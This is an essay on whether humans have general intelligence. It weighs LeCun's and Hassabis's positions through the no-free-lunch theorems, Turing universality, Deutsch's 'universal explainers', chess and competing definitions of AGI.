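LeCun told Fridman that there is a huge world of things "that we have no idea" about and that "we call that heat, by the way". He then offered entropy as another name for it, which is more accurate. Heat is energy that passes from hotter things to colder ones. Engineers measure it routinely, and its effects, such as melting ice, don't depend on what anyone knows.

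Entropy is related to missing information. In the standard formula S = k ln W, k is a constant and W is the number of arrangements of the molecules that would produce the same pressure, volume and temperature. For 25 litres of helium at room temperature, someone who knows only those measurements lacks about 1.3 × 10^25 bits of information about the arrangement, or 22 bits per atom. Yet anyone who uses the formula has to conceive of arrangements that they can't tell apart from the measurements alone.

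Physicists have found hidden order of the sort that LeCun suggested a gas might contain. In 1950, Erwin Hahn placed atomic nuclei in a magnetic field, where they turn like tiny tops. They first turned in step and gave off a radio signal, but some turned slightly faster than others, and the signal soon died away as if all order had gone. Hahn then applied a radio pulse that in effect put the fast nuclei behind the slow ones. When the fast nuclei caught up, the signal came back. No human sense can detect the order that survived while the signal was gone, but physicists understand it well enough to use it in hospital scanners.

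LeCun can still say that other structures have escaped everyone. His claim has some mathematical support because, as Goldblum and colleagues note, no general method can prove that a long string lacks a shorter description. Nobody can ever prove that the motion of a gas contains no undiscovered pattern, but this limit applies to machines as well as people.

### Scrambling the optic nerve

LeCun's better argument for human specialisation depends on how the brain is wired. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently reconnects each fibre to a random new place. The brain would still receive all the signals, but those from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where cells mostly connect to others nearby. LeCun says there is "no way in hell" that the child would learn to see as well as other people.

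This result would have nothing to do with the memory shortage in his calculation. Undoing the scrambling only requires knowing where each of the million fibres ought to go, and a list of those places takes about 20 million bits, less than a hundred-millionth of the memory he allows the brain. The child would have the information and plenty of memory to store the solution, but might have no way of learning it.

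Surgeons have not tried this on a baby, and the closest experiments keep neighbouring signals together. Starting in the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the brain's pathway for hearing. The auditory cortex developed a rough map of the visual scene and cells that responded to lines at particular angles. The ferrets could later use it to see, though less sharply than usual. So a piece of cortex can take on much of the work of another sense. But the fibres arrived in an orderly arrangement, which LeCun's device would destroy.

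Sensory substitution, in which a device presents the information of one sense through another, has the same weakness as a test of his claim. In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita built a chair with 400 vibrating points that reproduced a camera's picture on the sitter's back. Blind people learned to recognise objects with it, and after practising moving the camera themselves, they began to perceive the objects as in front of them. The weakness is that neighbouring points in the picture were also neighbours on the skin, so the chair preserved the picture's spatial layout.

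Animals can fail to adapt to much milder changes. In the 1940s, Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and newts and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back, but the animals snapped in the wrong direction at food and never learned to correct the error. People are more flexible. Those who wear goggles that invert the world learn to move around within a week or two. But inverting a picture is a much milder change than scrambling it, so LeCun's prediction that vision would suffer badly is plausible.

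Researchers have scrambled pictures for neural networks, and the effect depends on the network's design. Scrambling all the pictures in the same way makes no difference to what a fully connected network can learn. In such a network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel through its own adjustable weight. The weights start out random, and the design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours. If a set of weights works for ordinary pictures, the same weights in scrambled order work for scrambled pictures, and training is just as likely to find them. Scrambling does hurt convolutional networks, because they look for features in small patches of neighbouring pixels. LeCun helped invent these networks, and in the clip he compares the visual cortex to them.

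A learner can even discover the original layout. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so pixels that tend to brighten and darken together probably belong side by side. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues used this in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007) to recover the approximate positions of about a thousand scrambled pixels from about a thousand pictures. An engineer could build their method into a device that unscrambled the signals before they reached the child's brain.

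The thought experiment gives a good reason to call the visual cortex specialised, but it doesn't show that there is anything the child couldn't conceive of. People who have been blind from birth can learn geometry and optics, and the people who would work out how to repair the nerve are human too. The child's visual cortex would lack a suitable inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some answers to others that fit its data equally well. A normal visual cortex comes with the assumption that signals arriving close together are related, and the device makes that assumption false.

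### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show why every learner needs some inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose a task has n possible inputs and k possible answers, and a learner has seen the correct answers to m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions, or complete lists of answers, agree with what it has seen. For any input it hasn't seen, each of the k answers is correct in k^(n−m−1) of those functions, or 1/k of them. The data therefore narrow down the functions but don't favour any answer for an unseen input.

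The smallest interesting case has two on-off inputs and a yes-or-no answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are four input patterns, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. Suppose that the learner has seen three of the patterns:

| Input | Answer seen | "Yes if the inputs differ" | "Yes if at least one is on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | not yet seen | 0 | 1 |

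A function on these inputs consists of four answers. Three are now fixed, so only two of the sixteen functions remain, one for each column on the right. These two give different last answers, so whether a learner guesses 0 or 1, it is correct for exactly one of them. The same is true for each of the eight possible sets of first three answers, so every learner is correct for eight of the sixteen functions.

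David Wolpert's 1996 theorem has the same consequence for larger tasks. If all yes-or-no tasks count equally, every learner gets an average of 50% of the unseen cases right, even one that studies the data carefully and then guesses the opposite of what they suggest. Wolpert told the podcast Complexity that the theorem vindicates the annoying schoolchild who demands proof that one curve through the dots on a graph is better than another. If Jack beats Jill on every curve-fitting test at school, it doesn't logically follow that he will beat her in the outside world.

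Ebtekar and colleagues give an example where the theorem is harder to believe. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Nearly everyone will guess 0, on the assumption that f(x) = x. But the following function fits just as well, if the arithmetic wraps around after 18 as a clock's does after 12:

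f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The added product is zero at all three numbers seen so far, and at 0 it makes the answer 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and each possible answer comes from the same number of them, about 15 quintillion.

Statistical theory gives a reason to choose from a small family of functions, but no way to tell which small family contains the true one. A learner that chooses from a huge family can nearly always find a function that fits the examples by luck and then fails on new ones, which is called overfitting. The function f(x) = x belongs to a small family, the straight lines, of which there are only 361 in this case. But the stranger function also belongs to a family of 361, the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, so family size gives no reason to prefer f(x) = x.

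A learner also can't work out from experience alone which assumptions to use. Choosing assumptions because they worked on earlier tasks is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a population of creatures that each compute one function from birth. Each day, the creatures face a number and survive only if they answer with the same number. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in nineteen will pass the test on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Natural selection can't produce a useful bias unless the first population already favours some functions over others.

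They think real evolution had such a head start because molecules form simple mechanisms more easily than complicated ones. This matters for LeCun's remark that evolution fitted human intelligence to survival. Evolution could do so only because each generation faced dangers similar to those of the last. A brain that exploits such regularities may also be good at tasks no ancestor faced.

### Why real tasks are not spread evenly

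The theorems are so bleak because they give every possible task equal weight. In the two-input example, suppose that nine out of ten tasks that fit the first three answers follow the rule "yes if the inputs differ". A learner that guesses 0 will then be right nine times out of ten. It will still be wrong for one of the two functions, as the theorem requires, but that function seldom comes up. AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* makes the same point about whole universes. AGI would have to perform well only in our universe, and bad performance in universes without the same structure could offset this.

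Goldblum and colleagues measured some of that structure by testing whether a trained network could shorten a list of correct answers. With ten categories, a plain list of the right category for each picture takes about 3.3 bits per picture. If a network predicts the right category with high confidence, recording the answer takes very few bits, because only the network's mistakes need correcting. The researchers added the bits needed for these corrections to the bits needed for a compressed copy of the network. If the total is smaller than the plain list, the answers must have a pattern, because hardly any random list can be shortened. The total was much smaller for two standard picture collections and most of the data tables they tried.

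Goldblum and colleagues also took tables from areas like airline delays and online advertising, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column, and trained a convolutional network on the pictures. Such a network is designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. In these pictures they have no special connection, but the network still performed well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a further bias, a general preference for simple functions. The experiment shows that a learner designed for one sort of data can cope with another, though it differs from scrambling photographs, which destroys a useful layout that these tables never had.

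Language models have a similar preference. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities as the formulas needed to produce them became more complicated. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings favoured simple sequences. By Wolpert's theorem, such a model must predict the next bit with exactly 50% accuracy when averaged over every string of ten bits. It can do better on simple strings by doing worse on patternless ones.

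Goldblum and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions about which assumptions to build into a learner. Their measurements show that past data had structure, but expecting future data to have it too already relies on an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues think the theorems leave a real question about what justifies such a bias. Their answer starts from Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can run it exactly, because that would require determining which programs never finish. But they prove that another method can predict better than their version of it only to the extent that the other method's code already contains information about the data.

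Critics object that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so "simple" has no fixed meaning. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and measure length relative to the information a learner already has. Their result applies to an ideal learner with unlimited computing time, so it doesn't guarantee that any practical machine will be good at everything people care about. But the result makes it hard to argue from the no-free-lunch theorems that every kind of problem needs its own specialised learner.

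### Blake Richards's argument and Steven Byrnes's reply

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, used the theorems to argue against AGI in an interview with Michaël Trazzi. He said that no learning algorithm outperforms all others at every task, so any algorithm will either be good at some things and bad at others or be mediocre at everything. If AGI means a system that is "literally good at anything", he argued, it is mathematically impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same argument against the broadest definitions of AGI.

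Richards immediately restricted the claim. He said the theorem covers all possible tasks, including "really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do. For the tasks people do value, he had no proof, only the intuition that a system could be good at a remarkably wide range of them without covering everything. He granted that a machine could be as general as a human, perhaps more so, but he didn't believe that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about a grandmother's visit. Trazzi's summary, in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, makes it sound as if the theorem still rules out AGI when only economically valuable tasks count, although Richards had said he had no proof for those tasks.

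The remaining argument is a prediction based on how networks behaved at the time. Richards pointed to Gato, a system DeepMind introduced in 2022 and trained on many kinds of task. In his reading of the data, training on related tasks still helped more than training on all of them together. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from one early system. Goldblum and colleagues describe a trend in the other direction, in which a single type of network, the transformer, is now used for text, images and tables, which used to require separate designs.

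Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Response to Blake Richards*. Like Hassabis, he separates "general" from "universal", and he takes the "general" in AGI to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather". He also thinks Richards was picturing the wrong kind of machine, a fancier version of a program that folds proteins or produces text. A system as general as a competent human wouldn't need to know how to fold proteins. If asked to do it, the system would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, read the textbooks and try to invent it.

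Byrnes therefore rewrites each task on Richards's list as building a system to do it, such as a system to fold proteins or manage traffic. He imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and thirty years for any one of these projects. It's not outlandish to think von Neumann might succeed. Folding proteins and managing traffic have almost nothing in common, but working out what sort of system could do either job, and then building it, takes similar skills. If a machine with these skills were hopeless at some task, such as writing advertisements, it could train another machine to do it well. Richards had compared this arrangement to a society of specialists and wondered whether it would count as AGI, and Byrnes says it certainly would.

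The reply is convincing about human-level generality, but the no-free-lunch theorems still apply when the argument moves from doing tasks to building tools. Deciding what tool a new problem needs is itself a learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues' count shows that past successes would not help with that decision if all problems were equally likely. Von Neumann's skills carry over from physics to traffic because both belong to a world with shared regularities. Byrnes's argument relies on those regularities as much as the designers of ordinary learning algorithms do.

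Richards came close to Byrnes's picture. He could imagine an AI that was very good at writing code and produced other AIs "that might be good at other things". He didn't expect this to lead to runaway self-improvement, since a better programmer needn't be better at anything else. But a programmer that can produce a good system for whatever task comes up already provides much of the generality he doubted. The two men still disagree about whether one machine could do this across everything people value, and how much time and computing power it would take. The number of possible tasks has no bearing on these questions, which depend on the machines that people manage to build.

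## Whether the human brain can in principle learn anything computable

Hassabis's reply to LeCun depends on the discovery in the 1930s that a single machine can do the work of every other computing machine. Hassabis thinks the brain is roughly a machine of this kind, which would make it general however many tasks there are and whatever it has learned so far.

### One machine that can simulate all the others

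The British mathematician Alan Turing described these machines in a 1937 paper. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing reduced that job to its simplest parts. A Turing machine works on a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table gives the next action and the next state for each combination of state and symbol.

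Here is the table for a small machine with three states, A, B and C. It starts in state A at the left end of a row of 0s and 1s.

| State | Square holds 0 | Square holds 1 | Square is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | move right, stay in A | move right, go to B | write Y and stop |
| B | move right, go to C | move right, go to A | write N and stop |
| C | move right, go to B | move right, stay in C | write N and stop |

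If the tape holds 110, the machine goes from A to B, returns to A, stays there and writes Y. If the tape holds 101, it goes to B, then to C, stays in C and writes N. Anyone with a pencil can follow the table without knowing what Y and N mean.

This machine does only one job, but Turing showed how to build a universal machine that can do the job of any other. Its tape holds the table of another machine, M, in code, followed by M's data and a note of M's current state and position. The universal machine finds the row of M's table that applies, changes the data accordingly, updates the note and repeats. It is slower than M, but it simulates M, meaning that it always gets the same result from the same data. The right program can therefore make one computer carry out any algorithmic process, given enough memory and time (Quanta Magazine, 2015).

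A task is computable if some Turing machine can do it. Some precisely defined tasks are not computable, such as determining, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Therefore, even if a brain could learn anything computable, there would be tasks it couldn't do.

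### Hassabis's argument

In the post that The Decoder quotes, Hassabis said he meant his claim about learning anything computable "in the Turing Machine sense", as a claim about what a general system's architecture allows in theory. He then described human brains and AI foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) as "approximate Turing Machines".

This is consistent with his concession that finite systems have to specialise. A laptop with only tax software is specialised, but its owner can install a chess program without changing the hardware. A lawyer's brain holds a lot of law, and with a different education it would have held medicine instead.

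The machines are only approximate because no real machine has endless tape. A person with enough paper can run any program, because someone who can follow the three-state table can follow a longer one, including the table of a universal machine.

If learning means working out a rule from examples, the claim that one system could learn anything computable is false. When a predictor follows a program, the series that defeats it in the guessing game is itself computable. So if the brain works like a Turing machine, as Hassabis says, some computable series would defeat it too, even with unlimited time and memory. A student given the program for that series could run it, but she would be following instructions rather than learning from examples.

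So Hassabis is right that people can carry out any computable procedure in principle, but how much they can learn from examples depends on their inductive bias. His claim about learning depends on the real world having regularities, just as Byrnes's reply to Richards did.

Universality is also too common to be a good sign of intelligence. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. With a suitable starting pattern and a large enough grid, it can run any program, yet nobody considers the grid intelligent. Fortune reported that Hassabis told the Davos audience that today's foundation models are far from human-level intelligence. He also counts them as approximate Turing machines, so what they lack can't be universality.

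### What finite time and memory allow

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program. But they think this hardly matters, because people have finite memory, time and attention, and so "handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Time alone severely limits what a person can compute. Someone who carried out one step per second, sixteen hours a day, for fifty years would complete about a billion steps. An ordinary laptop does that many in a second or less. Many everyday programs would therefore take too long for anyone to finish by hand, even though a person could follow any single step.

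Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the number of possible functions, but that argument applies equally to every finite machine. The size of a problem is a poor guide to whether people can solve it. A round trip through 30 cities has about 4.4 × 10^30 possible routes, so a computer that checked a billion every second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe to check them all. Yet mathematicians have found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 points, using methods that rule out vast numbers of routes at once. Goldfeder and colleagues grant a similar point about planning, which is intractable in the worst case but often possible in practice.

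Their rejoinder refutes the view that universality in principle makes people good at everything in practice, but Hassabis didn't claim that, and his concession about finite systems already rules it out. The rejoinder also doesn't settle whether people can't handle some problems because they can't conceive the ideas involved, or only because the problems take more steps than they have time for.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

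David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, goes further than Hassabis and claims that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered him in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the passage.

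Deutsch replies that if Rees means our brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we lack some ability that no amount of speed or memory could supply, Deutsch argues, then Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained. Deutsch considers this equivalent to appealing to the supernatural.

The first half of this reply rests on physics. Deutsch (2008), in *What is Computation?*, points out that the known laws of physics involve only computable functions, although most mathematical functions aren't computable. He also holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, a principle described in Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*. Thinking is a physical process too, whether in a human or a machine. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*,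 concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from differences in speed and memory, which technology can remove.

Deutsch thinks understanding requires more than universal hardware. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that the ability to create new explanations is different in kind from anything existing programs did, and that apes lack it. But he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. So he thinks apes probably have adequate hardware but lack the right program. Humans might likewise lack some further program, in which case the universality of their brains wouldn't help them either.

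To exclude this possibility, Deutsch has to rely on the second half of his reply, which seems to me weaker. If Rees's aliens understand something we can't, then it is explicable, because they can explain it. They do so with physical brains, so nothing about this is supernatural. Deutsch also said in 2008 that there are presumably mathematical truths nobody can know, since the laws of physics give us only "a tiny window" on mathematics. That limit would apply to aliens too, so it isn't the kind Rees meant, but it shows that a truth can be out of reach without being supernatural.

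Patel objected that people differ too much for all of them to be universal explainers. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that such a large group can't all have defective brains, so they must lack knowledge, and perhaps the wish to acquire it. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. When Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might be the cause.

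This defence is hard to test, because one can always say that a person who fails to learn something didn't want to enough or had the wrong upbringing. Patel's examples also can't settle what humans as a species can learn, since other people have learned quantum computing.

Patel's example of a cat is more relevant. A cat may open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, even if it has never seen this done. Patel took this as a limited form of creativity, and if cats can have limited creativity, humans might too. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a sophisticated program that works in new surroundings, just as a wolf can chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen. He may be right about cats, but his argument also requires that there be no intermediate stage between being unable to explain anything and being able to explain everything. In *The Beginning of Infinity*,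 he admits that other levels are conceivable and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none.

### Running a program and understanding it

Suppose an alien understands something we can't. By Deutsch's principle, a person with enough time and paper could simulate the alien's brain. Would she then understand what the alien understands?

The three-state table suggests that she might not. It tests whether a number written in binary is divisible by three, and its states record whether the digits so far leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2. The row 110 stands for six, so it gets a Y, and 101 stands for five, so it gets an N. A clerk who knew every rule of the machine could give the right answer for thousands of rows without realising that they were numbers or that he was testing whether they were divisible by three. His case casts doubt on the suggestion in Scientific American's article that a complete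 understanding of the universal computer would, "in a sense", amount to an understanding of all physical processes.

The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his "Chinese room". A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with others. His replies convince people outside that he understands the language, but he doesn't. Some critics answer that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself still doesn't understand it, and a person simulating an alien would be in the same position.

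The clerk might eventually work out what his table does. If he tried it on the numbers from one to thirty and noticed that every third one got a Y, he would probably guess. But he would be recognising an idea he already had, and he might lack the idea behind the alien's program.

People can also understand things that they can't compute. A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch's book mentions the Ackermann function, which has three short rules:

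A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)

A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)), for m and n above zero.

The values soon become enormous. A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and nobody could write out A(5, 5). Yet students learn to prove that the rules always lead to an answer, and they can explain why the values grow so fast. Being able to compute something is therefore not enough for understanding it, nor is it always necessary.

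Deutsch has a better answer than simulation on paper. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain needed for love. An artificial device could send the rest of her brain the signals that the missing part would have sent, and she would feel love. A similar device might let a human have the alien's idea rather than imitate the alien's behaviour.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that such radical changes would create a different kind of intelligence. Deutsch's remark about apes strengthens this objection. If rebuilding a brain counts as extending what its owner can understand, then chimpanzees can understand quantum theory, because someone could in principle rebuild a chimpanzee's brain. Rees and McGinn were asking about human minds as they are now. People might one day turn themselves into beings with wider understanding, but that doesn't show that they can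 conceive everything now.

### What tools and other people add

Some tools improve people's understanding without any need to rebuild the brain. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes people's inability to reason in more than a few dimensions as a basic psychological limitation. Mathematics is one tool that gives people a way around this limitation.

Suppose a square with sides of length 4 is divided into quarters, and each quarter contains a circle of radius 1. A small circle fits in the middle, touching all four. The centre of the square is √2 from the centre of each large circle, so the small circle has a radius of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With a cube and eight balls, the radius of the small ball is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. In n dimensions, it is √n − 1. In ten dimensions, the radius is about 2.16, so the ball sticks out of the box, whose walls are only 2 from the centre.

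Nobody can picture this, but the reason is easy to follow. With each added dimension, the balls in the corners get farther from the centre and leave more room in the middle, while the walls stay where they are. Someone who works through the algebra knows what the symbols mean and why the result is true, unlike Searle's man. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a reply to LeCun, argues that people are general because they move part of their thinking into proofs, symbols and tools that go beyond their natural intuitions.

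Instruments also help, though they don't always supply what a person lacks. Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as something animals do that humans can't do at a high level. Sailors use sonar to find submarines by their echoes, but they don't learn what it is like to be a bat by reading a sonar screen.

Collaboration makes it harder to say who understands an idea. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, takes up more than ten thousand pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred people. Hardly anyone has mastered the entire proof, so mathematicians know the result partly because they trust one another's work.

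*From Notebooks to Institutions* describes a difficulty, known as cognitive bloat, with the idea that a whole community has a single mind. If a notebook can be part of someone's thinking, so can many other things, until the thinking is too spread out to belong to one person. The philosopher Andy Clark therefore proposed that a tool counts as part of someone's thinking only if they normally have it available, find it easy to consult and trust it about as automatically as memory. A colleague's proof usually fails the last condition, since a good mathematician checks it.

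Whether to consider one person or a civilisation depends on the question. Civilisation is the natural choice for asking what humans can achieve, because nobody builds an airliner alone. But for an idea to be conceivable to humans, some person has to grasp it. Otherwise, a large group could produce correct answers that depend on the idea without anyone understanding it, as in the Chinese room.

### The dispute over chess

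LeCun said that humans "suck" at chess because they can't search the tree of possible moves well enough. The tree grows quickly, from 400 possible sequences after each player has moved once to 197,281 after each has moved twice. Goldfeder and colleagues go further, arguing that even Magnus Carlsen isn't good at chess compared with the best computers, and that he seems good only because other humans are worse.

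A person with unlimited time and paper could play perfect chess by listing every position and working backwards from the checkmates. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. All remaining positions are draws. Most players could understand this method in a few minutes, but no person or machine has ever carried it out because there are roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. Hassabis is right that a human could compute the answer in principle, but LeCun is also right that this doesn't help anyone playing an actual game.

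Deutsch points out that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from narrowing the search to more promising moves, so computers don't win by searching everything either. LeCun's point therefore supports the claim that humans don't have universal intelligence, since they fall well short of the best known performance at a task with simple rules. It doesn't show that they can learn only a narrow range of tasks.

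Hassabis's point that humans invented chess, science and the 747 concerns that range. It supports the view that humans are general in the sense that they can take up new kinds of task. It also counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' view that people adapt well only to tasks they evolved to address, since our ancestors never needed to design an airliner. LeCun could still answer that people invent only what they can imagine.

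Hassabis also credits humans with what they achieved together and with tools, while LeCun judges a single player without tools. Counting tools makes humans superb chess players, since they can use the programs they wrote, but excluding tools means that no human has ever built a 747.

Deutsch treats the freedom to choose one's own goals as part of general intelligence. An AGI in his sense could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, choose an interesting move over a winning one, or invent a new game. A chess program can only try to win, because its designers gave it that one fixed goal. But a machine that could learn any game its owner picked would have a very wide range of abilities, even if it never preferred one game to another.

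## What people mean by general intelligence

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether the same human achievements show general intelligence, largely because they mean different things by "general". Step 2 of the argument from human limits uses the strictest possible standard, which is that a general intelligence would have no gaps. A single idea that humans cannot conceive would therefore disqualify them. Few of the definitions researchers have proposed are that strict.

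### Success across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the widest definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They informally define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to it. Part of that response is a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing.

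Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, a guess of one is right only 18% of the time, and a guess of two is right 81% of the time. A player who notices this and switches will do well with either pair of coins, while a machine built always to guess one will do well only with the fair pair. Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess. Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

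Their formula adds up an agent's success across environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, and E is the set of all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π collects in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

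Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit program and a complex one with a 6-bit program. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−6) = 1/64. Ann collects 0.8 of the possible reward in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, while Bob does the reverse:

Ann: 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/64 ≈ 0.103

Bob: 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/64 ≈ 0.038

Ann scores almost three times as much as Bob, although their results are mirror images. Real environments have much longer programs, and one whose program is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10^30 times less weight.

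Being unable to conceive of an idea would therefore barely lower humans' measured intelligence if the idea mattered only in a few very complex environments. The effect could be larger if the idea mattered in simple ones. McGinn thought the true theory of consciousness might be quite simple, so an idea that humans cannot conceive of need not be complicated.

Nobody knows how well humans would score. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, guesses that they would get very low scores, because people would be very bad at predicting a complicated Turing machine picked at random. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such machines. The formula also gives complicated machines very little weight, so this example is weak evidence of a low human score.

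Even the best possible agent would have weaknesses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, describes AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest score the formula allows. No computer can run AIXI exactly. It has the best weighted average, but other agents beat it in some environments. For example, two environments might begin identically, with a choice between two doors. In one, the left door leads to a reward and the right door to a cell with no way out. In the other, the doors are swapped. An agent that improves its chances in one of these environments worsens them in the other.

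So if general intelligence means doing well in every computable environment, step 2 is true, but nothing could be generally intelligent, however much memory it had. If it means having a high total score, step 2 is false, because a gap only lowers the score.

The score is also hard to turn into a test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can only approach it with more and more computation. The weights are controversial too. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this motivation for a definition of intelligence. With different weights, the same gap could lower an agent's score by much more or much less.

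### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that tests of finished skills measure the wrong thing, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training data. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. This measure accounts for what the learner already knew, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise to the new tasks.

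Suppose two people learn a card game to the same standard, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. If the first had already spent years playing a nearly identical game, her faster learning would be weak evidence that she is more intelligent.

Chollet measures learning efficiency over a chosen range of tasks. If a task required an idea that humans cannot conceive, they would never learn to do it, and their efficiency at it would be zero. But this would count against them only if the range included that task. Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and he recommends measuring machines against humans.

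He also created a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for this kind of learning. A score on the puzzles isn't the same as efficiency in his sense, which also depends on how much relevant training a system had beforehand. Since the people who wrote the puzzles know the answers, the test can't reveal any idea that humans are unable to conceive.

### Matching the breadth of humans

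The most popular definitions use humans as the standard. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that they based their test for AGI on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from human test results.

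Hendrycks and his co-authors gave equal weight to ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories, which nearly everyone does all day without trying.

This test contains only things that educated adults can do, so an idea that no human can conceive could not lower a human's score or raise a machine's. A machine that understood such ideas but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation would still lose its 10% for memory.

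Meredith Ringel Morris and co-authors, again including Legg, replaced the single standard with several levels, based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "emerging" AGI does a wide range of mental tasks about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" one does them at least as well as the median skilled adult, and one at the highest level outperforms everyone. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) notes that Morris and her co-authors placed the leading language models of the time at the emerging level.

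The top level can include abilities that no human has, such as communicating with animals, so a machine could get credit there for conceiving an idea that humans cannot. But a human, or a machine with human abilities, could still count as general at the lower levels without conceiving such ideas.

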